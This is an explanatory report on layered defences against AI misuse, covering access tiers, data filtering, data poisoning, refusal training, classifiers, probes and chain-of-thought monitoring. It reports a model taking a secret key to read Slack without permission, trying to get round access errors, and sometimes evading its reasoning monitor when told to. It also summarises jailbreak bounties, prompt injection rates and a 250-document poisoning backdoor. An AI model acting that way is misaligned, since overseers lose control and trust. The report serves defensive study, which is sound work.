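The public version of the earlier Fable 5 had an unusual restriction. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that it automatically passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so an honest user might get a worse answer instead of none. This approach depends on the weaker model being unable to do serious harm. Nearly all the cases in Anthropic's misuse report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so the report is not entirely reassuring on that point.

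Tiers deny the extra abilities to people who would use them well but don't qualify. OpenAI's cyber programme accepts individuals, but its biology research programme is for organisations, so an independent biologist appears to have no equivalent route. Tiers can fail when someone steals an account or a vetted user goes beyond the approved purpose, and OpenAI includes both in its threat model. Outsiders have little chance of judging the vetting when they don't know who passed it.

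### Businesses that build on the model

Many people who use a model never deal with its provider, because they use it through another business's product, such as a coding tool or a security product built on the provider's API. The provider can write its rules into its contract with that business, but it depends on the business to know its users and act against those who break the rules.

A provider often doesn't know who is using its model, because a single business's account may carry requests from thousands of people. If one of them asks for something dangerous, the provider can act against the whole business or rely on the business to find that person. OpenAI lets businesses attach a "safety identifier" to their requests so that it can act against just one end user, but the identifier is optional.

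OpenAI's monitoring of Astra for unintended behaviour also depends on how the business connects. It doesn't cover the Chat Completions interface, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through a newer interface, OpenAI can raise an alert but can't link the requests together or pause the conversation automatically. An alert helps only if the business has arranged to receive it and someone there reads it. Each business also decides how far to restrict the websites and desktop applications Astra may use.

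Tiered access can also extend to a vetted customer's own clients. Axios reports that OpenAI lets Daybreak members such as Accenture, IBM and Cisco build its cyber models into security products and services for their clients. OpenAI has vetted the member, but it may never have dealt with the client. If the member checks its clients less carefully than OpenAI checked the member, those weaker checks determine who gets access. OpenAI could reduce this problem by requiring end-user identifiers for its models' riskiest abilities and by auditing the members' checks. That would take the members time and require them to share more about their clients.

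### Suspending accounts

Suspension comes last because it depends on evidence of what an account has done. As milder measures, OpenAI can monitor an account more closely, make the model refuse more, ask the user to apply for trusted access, or withdraw access to the model's most advanced biological or cyber abilities. It suspends or bans accounts in more serious cases. It concedes that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" and that its automated systems may flag some valuable defensive work.

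Even a justified ban can come too late. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group, and estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It confirmed that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded.

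The campaign's length and intensity eventually exposed it, but only after it had begun. The bans ended the group's use of those accounts but could not recover stolen data. Anthropic can see only what happens on Claude, so it could not have tracked the group's activity if the group had switched to another company's model.

### What misuse reports leave out

The espionage case is one of many that Anthropic has published. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a large extortion operation, a North Korean scheme to obtain jobs by fraud, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware made with AI. The September 2026 report covers seven kinds of harm, including surveillance, fraud and influence campaigns.

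These reports are good evidence that serious misuse happens and that the company catches some of it, but much weaker evidence of how common it is. Anthropic says the 2026 cases are its most notable and novel, not typical ones. Guru and colleagues also studied a selected group, 832 banned accounts with enough detail to analyse. Among those accounts, the share of users at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year studied to 56% in the second. The researchers think attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

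An absence of cases is also hard to interpret. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models in the period covered by the 2026 report, apart from one case of distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers. The extra safeguards and vetting may well be the reason. But Fable 5 had been on general release for less than three months when the period ended, and attackers who evaded detection would not appear in the report.

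A provider could roughly estimate how many malicious operations it misses by comparing independent sources. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company learns of suspicious activity from its own tools and enforcement staff, from intelligence partners, and from public information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its internal methods find 80 malicious operations in a year and outsiders find 20, with 10 appearing on both lists. The internal methods caught half of what the outsiders found. If the two lists are independent, the internal methods probably caught about half of all operations, so the total is about 160. The provider would then know of 90 and have missed about 70.

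The real number would probably be higher, because the lists are unlikely to be independent. Noisy attackers are easier for everyone to notice, and Guru and colleagues found that the type and volume of techniques the most dangerous users employ often look ordinary.

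## Choosing and cleaning the training data

Account checks and bans don't change what a model can do, so an attacker who gets past them can use all of its abilities. A developer can act earlier, by choosing what the model learns from. Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. In this stage, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web.

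### Ignorance and refusal

Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests but leaves its knowledge in place, so a user who gets round the refusal may still get help with a pathogen. If the subject was filtered out of the training data, the model has no answer to give. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about its filtering research, argues that suppressing knowledge after training is a plausible defence only where users reach the model through an interface that the developer monitors.

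In the formula for setting the bar, refusals and classifiers raise b, the share of attempts that the safeguards defeat. A data filter lowers p₁, the attacker's chance of success with the model's help, so it can still help when every other layer has failed. But honest researchers also lose the model's knowledge of the filtered material, and a developer that finds a mistake in its filter has to repeat at least part of an expensive training run.

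### From keyword list to finished model

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind that post, describes a filter in unusual detail. The researchers worked with biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself, and their process has five steps.

1. A cheap screen checks every document for keywords. The researchers used a language model to draw up the list from 24,453 documents on risky biology. About 92% of the documents in the main training collection passed this screen and needed no further check.
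2. A classifier scores the rest, because a word such as "pathogen" also turns up in school textbooks and food-safety advice. The researchers trained theirs on about 198,000 labelled documents.
3. The developer removes documents that score above a chosen threshold, then makes up the lost amount by repeating some text or drawing on a larger pool.
4. It trains a model from scratch on the result. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).
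5. It tests the model's dangerous and ordinary knowledge, and compares the scores with those of a twin trained on unfiltered text.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that training took. Testing the filtered model needs care, because a model can score 46% on the standard four-option quiz about risky biology just by picking the longest answer. The researchers therefore also used a version without the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. It also matters to compare the filtered model with a twin trained on unfiltered data. The developers of Evo 2, a biological model, left viral genomes out of its training data, but according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), nobody knows how well it would have performed without the filter.

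O'Brien and colleagues didn't use the full process for most of their training. Their stronger filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document the keywords caught, 8.4% of the main collection. The filtered models lost no measurable general ability, and they did no better than chance on a version of the quiz that showed them one answer at a time.

### Missed documents and lost ones

Every filter misses some dangerous documents and removes some useful ones, and its threshold determines the balance between these two errors. As an invented example, suppose a collection of one million documents contains 1,000 dangerous ones.

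| Threshold | Dangerous documents caught | Harmless documents flagged | Dangerous documents left | Harmless documents lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 0.1% | 200 | 999 |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 |
| Strict | 99% | 5% | 10 | 49,950 |

Going from the middle threshold to the strict one removes 40 more dangerous documents, but also about 40,000 more harmless ones. Many of the harmless documents would be ordinary biology and chemistry, which most resemble the dangerous ones.

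*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six classifiers that Anthropic's researchers tested for filtering out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The most accurate on their test documents was a large language model with written instructions, but it was too expensive to run on the whole collection. Adding it as a second step after a small classifier made the filter worse, and the resulting model knew slightly more about weapons than one trained with no filter. The researchers suspect that their test documents, which other models had written, were unlike real web pages. A developer therefore can't rely on a classifier's test score and has to train a model to find out whether the filter works.

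With the small classifier alone, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's margin over guessing. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is modest because the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing and had little dangerous knowledge to lose.

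Filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents could preserve more useful training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used a classifier that judged each token in context, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. In one version, the model could see the flagged tokens but did not learn to predict them, and in another, a placeholder replaced them. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which have too little dangerous ability to measure, so they used medicine as a stand-in for the knowledge to remove and biology for the related knowledge to keep.

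Removing individual tokens from the training data preserved more of the model's knowledge of biology than removing whole documents, for the same loss of medical knowledge. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document removal, the figure was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models.

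This trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples a filter misses. They also labelled their data with models far more capable than the ones they were training, which a developer at the frontier cannot do. Even a small increase in the labelling error rate made the filter noticeably less effective. A developer can compensate by removing much more text and training a larger model, but ordinary performance suffers.

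*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping the dangerous sentences and putting a marker in front of them, because dangerous and harmless science share so many words and ideas that it is hard to remove one without damaging the other. But the model still learns what the marked sentences say. Chen and colleagues raise this objection to an older method of the same kind, and point out that attackers may be able to extract the knowledge.

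### How long the ignorance lasts

Anyone who has a model's weights can try to teach it what the developer left out by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of text. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of risky biology text, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training.

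The researchers also fine-tuned the models on harmless encyclopedia text, much as a business might adapt a model to its own documents. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of those topics.

The researchers are cautious about how much protection the 10,000 steps provide, because somebody who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. Their own attempts took about 17 hours on two processors. They think good training material may be harder to get than computing power. The standard set of risky-biology documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. This is plausible, but they didn't test how much material an attacker would need.

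Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for ordinary document filtering. At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring a model's medical knowledge took 1.5 times as much text after document filtering as after unlearning, and 13 times as much after token removal. The two studies used different measures and compared filtering with different alternatives, so they don't directly conflict, but together they suggest that durability depends heavily on the filter.

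Besides filtering the data, a developer may also be able to push the model away from a subject during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added pretraining steps that did this for medical knowledge. Restoring that knowledge then took more than 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. Their result is for a model with one billion parameters, far smaller than commercial ones.

### Dangerous material in the prompt

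The main weakness of a filtered model is that it can still use information removed from its training data when a user or tool supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. A search tool can supply the same material, so the user doesn't have to know which paper to look for.

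The researchers reply that if a search tool can find the material, so can the user, and the model then adds little. That seems right for a model that only repeats a passage, but less convincing for one that can compare twenty papers, notice which is wrong and explain the rest to a beginner. Their experiments couldn't settle this, because the models had no training as assistants and answered multiple-choice questions.

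Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstracts, something filtering failed to do. But none of the defences, alone or together, worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts.

Filtering can also be combined with refusal training, though a model that has never read about a subject might have trouble recognising it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

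Filtering is poorly suited to some dangers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. They cite *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which found that models trained on data cleaned of toxic text were sometimes easier to attack. In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues point out that strong coding skills serve both honest programmers and cyberattackers, so a developer could hardly remove the skills that help attackers without damaging one of its main products.

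### Why open-weight models depend on it most

Of the safety layers that remain after a developer releases a model's weights, missing knowledge is the most robust, but the developer has only one chance to get the filter right. Open-weight models are also the most vulnerable to users supplying the missing material. The provider of a hosted model can watch for dangerous documents in prompts and search results. Rathi and Radford add that a filtered model would have to reason at length about an unfamiliar subject, which gives the provider's classifiers more to detect. No provider sees the prompts, search results or reasoning of a downloaded model. A filter on an open-weight model is therefore probably most effective against the novice in the threat model, who can't tell which papers matter, and least effective against a team that includes a biologist.

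A provider that keeps its weights private needs a filter less and may want vetted customers to have the knowledge a filter would remove. It could offer the public a filtered model and vetted customers a fuller one. Rathi and Radford found that the provider could make the fuller model by adding the missing material to the filtered one at reasonable cost, instead of training it from scratch.

### Illegal images

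Developers have to remove some material whatever its effect on the model. Sexual images of children are illegal to possess in most countries, and copying them harms the victims again. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reported that a Stanford study had found 3,226 suspected instances of such material in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion and other products. The organisation that made the dataset withdrew it, but developers had already trained models on it.

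The usual check is hashing, which reduces each file to a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. It takes little compute and makes few mistakes on known images, but it can't find an image that nobody has reported before.

A filter for child sexual abuse material has a second purpose, which is to help the police protect the children in it. Amazon kept the images out of its models, but the police could do little for the children. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) says that the company removed hundreds of thousands of suspected items before training, but that child safety officials complained it had not told them where the material came from. According to *The Work Never Stops*, by NCMEC, the American centre that receives such reports, Amazon's AI services sent 1.1 million of the more than 1.5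 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, and none of Amazon's had information that investigators could act on. More than 12,000 of the others concerned abuse material in training data. NewsX's *How Did Amazon Detect So Much Child Sexual Abuse Material* says that nearly all the material Amazon reported came from external sources such as the public web, and that the company tends to over-report. A developer that records the source of each file as it collects it could keep abuse material out of its models and also help investigators trace it.

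Clean data doesn't guarantee that an image generator is safe, because the generator may be able to combine what it learned from innocent pictures of children with what it learned from adult pornography. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated abuse imagery.

### Planted documents

A filter for dangerous subjects won't necessarily stop data poisoning, in which somebody writes text to teach the model a hidden behaviour. If the behaviour appears only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase, ordinary tests will probably miss it.

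In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attack's success depends on the number of planted documents and hardly on their share of the training data. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the total. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, for example 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion.

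The planted behaviour was only to produce gibberish after the trigger, and more complicated behaviour may take more documents. The researchers also didn't test whether a behaviour planted in pretraining survives realistic safety training. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the planted behaviour. The study does show that developers can't count on the size of their data to dilute an attack, but it doesn't establish that 250 documents would be enough to subvert a commercial model.

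An attacker still has to get the documents into the collection. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that public discussion pages offer a way in, and provides a method for estimating how much planted text survives web crawling and cleaning. If cleaning removed 99% of planted documents, an attacker who needed 250 would have to plant 25,000, which would be easier to notice. Developers can also look for hidden behaviour in the finished model. They would need to do this anyway, because in work cited by Souly and colleagues, a model learned a planted behaviour that never appeared in its training text.

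### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can read a usage policy and test a model's refusals, but they can see almost nothing of a data filter. If a hosted model fails to answer a dangerous question, it could lack the knowledge, it could have been trained to refuse, or a classifier could have blocked the answer. Researchers can at least fine-tune an open-weight model and see how fast the knowledge returns, since a quick return suggests that the model had it all along.

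Developers publish little that would help others judge their filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method or with what success. More recently, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists duplicates, sexual content and personal data among its filtering targets and promises to detect "individual harms" in future, but gives no amounts or error rates. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, requires a summary of the datasets. Neither law requires developers to report how many dangerous documents their filters missed.

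Developers can reasonably keep the list of removed documents secret, because attackers could use it to find dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues withheld theirs but released their code and models. A developer could still publish the share of text it removed, its estimated error rates and the scores of matching models trained on filtered and unfiltered text without revealing much. Secrecy also hides other uses of filters. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, warns that filters can remove historical events or political viewpoints as well as weapons research.

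Even an auditor with full access would struggle to find rare documents by sampling. An auditor who read 3,000 random documents and found none dangerous could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 was dangerous. A collection of 500 million documents could still contain nearly 500,000 dangerous ones.

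## Training the model and watching it in use

Some dangerous documents will get past any data filter, and many developers want their models to be capable in advanced biology and chemistry anyway. Developers therefore design the next layers for a model that can do harm. They train it not to, then check its conversations, internal signals and written reasoning for signs that the training has failed.

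### Refusing, or answering only the safe part

After pretraining, a model will continue almost any text, including a recipe for a nerve agent. Developers change this with further training. In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. If raters score refusals higher than such recipes, the model learns to refuse. In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues point out that raters can be inconsistent or systematically wrong, and that developers struggle to specify good behaviour precisely enough to cover every real use.

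Developers also use adversarial training, in which they create attacks and train the model to resist them, but attackers keep finding new ones. Bengio and colleagues cite a crowdsourced study that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks.

A flat refusal can withhold useful information along with the dangerous part. Someone who asks how a nerve agent affects the body may be a medical student, and a model can explain the physiology without explaining how to make the agent. OpenAI therefore measures "safe completion", which is whether the model's words and actions stay within the safety policy, rather than whether it refused. On difficult conversations modelled on real use, Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and was also less likely to refuse harmless ones. Improving on both is a real gain because a developer can easily improve either result by making the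 other worse.

Refusal training adds almost no computation once the model is in use, because the model writes the refusal itself. Its main drawback is that the model sometimes refuses requests it should answer, which users notice and complain about. Harmful answers are much harder to detect, because an attacker who gets one has no reason to report it. Developers have to find those failures by attacking the model themselves, and the results depend heavily on who writes the attacks.

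In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page or document for an AI agent to find. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks in OpenAI's tests. Gray Swan, a company that makes tools for automated red-teaming, tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the failure rate in OpenAI's tests, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed only about 3% of the time.

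Training can also reduce unintended behaviour. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of cases, and Astra in 3.4%. Written instructions about when to ask the user for approval cut Sol's rate to 8.0%, but Astra's only to 3.0%. Presumably Astra had already learned most of what the instructions required.

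### Classifiers on requests and answers

A model that someone has talked into giving harmful help can't reliably judge its own answer, so developers add classifiers that don't take part in the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's system, which starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. For example, the list permits explaining school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals.

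A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers on both kinds of subject. The researchers translate and reword these examples, add known attacks, and train two classifiers on the result. One checks the user's request, and the other scores the answer after every token, so it can stop the model mid-sentence. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the list and generates new examples.

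Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, about 183 of whom actively took part. The testers tried to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on most harmful requests in a field. The researchers focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice would need reliable help with many steps, not just one answer.

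The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The classifiers reduced successful attacks much more than refusal training did. On a sample of the testers' prompts, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one trained to refuse. Adding the request classifier cut this to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%.

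However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for a usable product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%, and it blocked over 95% of a set of automated attacks. When the improved method used the prototype's broader weapons rules, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. The human testers never attacked the improved version, so the best evidence of robustness and the acceptable refusal rate come from different systems.

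The trial also uncovered a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found this error. A developer that tests only the classifier would miss this kind of fault.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier mostly raises false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

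harmful requests caught = 100 × 95% = 95

harmless requests flagged = 9,999,900 × 0.5% ≈ 50,000

Only about 1 flag in 500 is correct. The share of correct flags depends on how common harmful requests are as well as on how accurate the classifier is, which is known as the base-rate problem. Catching all 100 harmful requests would hardly change that share. To raise it, the provider has to reduce false alarms, which usually takes a more capable and more expensive classifier.

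The developer can run a cheap first screen on every request and send only the suspicious ones to the expensive classifier. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first screen costs a hundredth as much per request as the single classifier in the first example, and that it sends on 98 of the 100 harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. The second classifier costs five times as much per request as that single classifier. It catches 95 of the 98 harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones that reach it. The totals are as follows.

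| | One classifier | Cheap screen, then costly classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the main classifier reads | 10 million | About 500,000 |
| Harmful requests caught | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless requests blocked | About 50,000 | About 5,000 |
| Share of blocks that are right | About 1 in 500 | About 1 in 54 |
| Computing cost | 100% | 26% |

The two-stage system blocks a tenth as many harmless requests and costs about a quarter as much. A false alarm at the first screen leads only to a second check, but a harmful request that the first screen misses never reaches the second classifier. Developers therefore set the first screen to pass on far more requests than it needs to.

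An average rate of wrongful blocking doesn't show which users are affected most. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions. Chemists could therefore run into wrongful refusals every day, even if most users never notice them.

### A nearly free first screen

The cheapest first screen uses work that the model has already done. As a model processes each token, it computes thousands of internal numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to estimate how likely the conversation is to be harmful. For a token with activations ψ, weights W and a constant b, the estimate is:

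probability of harm = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a probe on an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

Training the probe is hard because the researchers label whole conversations, but the probe has to score each token. A harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences, and a probe that learns to flag those sentences will also block harmless answers that begin the same way. To deal with this, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens and weighted the training toward the passages that looked most harmful.

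On about 7,000 recorded conversations with red-teamers, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. A probe works only on the model whose activations it was trained on, so a developer needs a new one for each model. If the probe misses an attack, it raises no alarm, although a slower check may find the attack later.

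Anthropic built the successor to its 2025 design around such a probe after further testing exposed weaknesses in that design. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. Testers tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons, and the researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

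| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design: separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

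In the last system, the probe checks every conversation and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving them nearly equal weight. This takes about a fortieth of the compute needed to run the single classifier on everything. If the 2025 design still added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, the new one would add less than 1%.

The saving is the most convincing result. The paper compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% in 2025, but the researchers' rebuilt version of the old design had a rate of only 0.073%, so changes other than the new architecture probably account for most of the drop.

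The gain in robustness is even less certain. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the new system and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. But if the new system were no stronger than the single classifier, and vulnerabilities turned up at a steady rate, testers would still have had a nearly even chance of finding one or none in 198,000 attempts. Even at the 2025 design's rate, the chance would have been about 12%. The bounty programme's rules and the protected models also changed between tests.

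Bounty testers may not be the strongest attackers either. They found no universal jailbreak in the third system, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. The fourth system's record may change if experts attack it with similar effort.

Other developers can copy much of this work. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages, the first of which checks whether a conversation is about biology. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) recommend screening requests, reasoning and answers, using either the text or the model's activations. They found that the cost of breaking leading models varied more than a hundredfold, and argue that publicly described methods already in use could prevent the failures they found.

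### Monitoring the model's reasoning

Weapons classifiers don't catch unintended behaviour. In one of OpenAI's simulations, a user asked Astra to find out why a system was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat app, without asking the user's permission.

To catch behaviour like this, OpenAI uses a second model that reads Astra's chain of thought together with its actions and their results. If the monitor finds severe misbehaviour, the system can intervene automatically. The most urgent alerts go straight to the security team. OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had extended this monitoring to all external use of Astra with tools, "with significant compute cost", but it didn't publish an amount. False alarms can also waste time by interrupting honest work.

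A monitor can often detect serious damage, such as the deletion of a customer's data, from a model's actions alone. Actions are much less useful for detecting a model that deliberately does badly on a test, because its wrong answers look like honest mistakes. In OpenAI's ordinary tests, monitors with access to the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors with access only to actions. When OpenAI's researchers told the model to carry out sabotage secretly, monitors with access to actions did much better than those with access only to the reasoning. OpenAI therefore has good reason to give its production monitor both the reasoning and the actions.

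The monitor depends on the model writing down what matters. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra tends to write shorter and less informative reasoning, can do more without writing any, and has more control over what it writes. When researchers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that it could hide complicated reasoning in ordinary text, which suggests that evasion is largely limited to tasks it can do without written reasoning.

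OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it behaved better than Sol in alignment tests. In one test, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and the monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. But the monitor judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, so a model that reveals less in its reasoning could get fewer flags without behaving better. Tests based on what the models did are more reassuring. In one of these, Sol tried to get round a barrier, such as an access error, in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%.

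The base-rate problem is extreme at the top severity level of OpenAI's monitor, which is for actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. The only alerts at that level have been false alarms or responses to staged tests. OpenAI has no confirmed real cases on which to measure the monitor's success, so it has to stage them. In one test, it gave Astra a coding task and a secret sabotage task. A specialised monitor with the full record caught nearly all the successful sabotage, but the production system sometimes failed to give it the highest priority, so an alert might wait in a queue while the damage continues.

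Outside experts also worry about what other developers will do. Fortune (2026) reports that several objected to OpenAI's use of looped transformers, a design in which the model passes information through the same layers repeatedly. They worried mainly that competitors would take the technique further and build models whose reasoning nobody could read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that the new architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but this doesn't address the concern about future models.

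OpenAI had reason to expect this weakness. Gizmodo notes that its researchers co-authored a paper in mid-2025 that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". For example, punishing a model for incriminating reasoning might teach it to leave the evidence out. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra, and is still investigating why the model's control increased during training. It promises not to accept further losses beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it doesn't name the limit, which weakens the promise. OpenAI is also exploring monitors that read activations, which would depend less on what the model writes.

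### Reviewing usage afterwards

After conversations end, a provider can search its logs for harmful projects that a user has split into innocent-looking requests. Software groups related activity, and staff examine the most suspicious cases. OpenAI also gives the model some of this information through what it calls safety context, which combines warning signs from a user's separate conversations.

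Delay in catching misuse matters less for some threats than for others. OpenAI expects someone who wants to make a biological weapon to need repeated, tailored help, so it is less concerned about a single answer that gets past one layer. A review that finds the user after a week may still prevent the attack. But an agent can delete a database or break into another company's system within minutes, and a review the next day can only help with the clean-up, so OpenAI monitors Astra's actions in real time.

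Later review doesn't slow down the model's answers and causes no refusals unless staff act on a mistaken finding. Its main drawback is the number of staff it needs. If each flag takes five minutes to check, the 50,000 daily flags from the single classifier would need more than 500 people working eight-hour shifts, while the 5,000 from the two-stage system would need about 53. In practice, providers have to let software rank the flags and have staff read only the top of the list, so a harmful case with a low score may never reach a person.

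Providers tend to learn of review failures late and from outsiders, when a victim, the police or another company traces an attack to an account the provider had missed. Gaps in coverage can last even longer. Anthropic, for example, left contractor traffic unfiltered for 11 months. A provider can look for both problems by secretly planting realistic test cases in its traffic and recording how many its staff find and how long they take.

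## How the layers add up, and when they fail together

A provider can plant test cases to learn how often each of its layers fails. But an attacker has to get past all of them, so the provider also needs to know how often they all fail on the same attempt. It can't calculate this from the separate failure rates unless the layers fail independently, which they often don't.

### Multiplying the miss rates

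Suppose an account check misses 10% of harmful attempts, a classifier misses 5%, and the model's refusal training misses 20%. If the layers are independent, a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely, and the share of attempts that gets past all three is:

10% × 5% × 20% = 0.1%

Now keep those rates, but let 1% of attempts defeat every layer for one shared reason, such as a stolen account with looser safeguards. That leaves the account check with 9 percentage points of misses of its own, the classifier with 4 and the refusal training with 19. If the layers are independent on the other 99% of attempts, the total is:

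1% + 99% × (9/99 × 4/99 × 19/99) ≈ 1.07%

About eleven times as many attempts now get through, but each layer still misses the same share as before, so a developer that tested the layers one at a time would see no difference. A fourth layer with the same weakness wouldn't help much, because it could stop at most the 0.07% of attempts that get through without exploiting that weakness.

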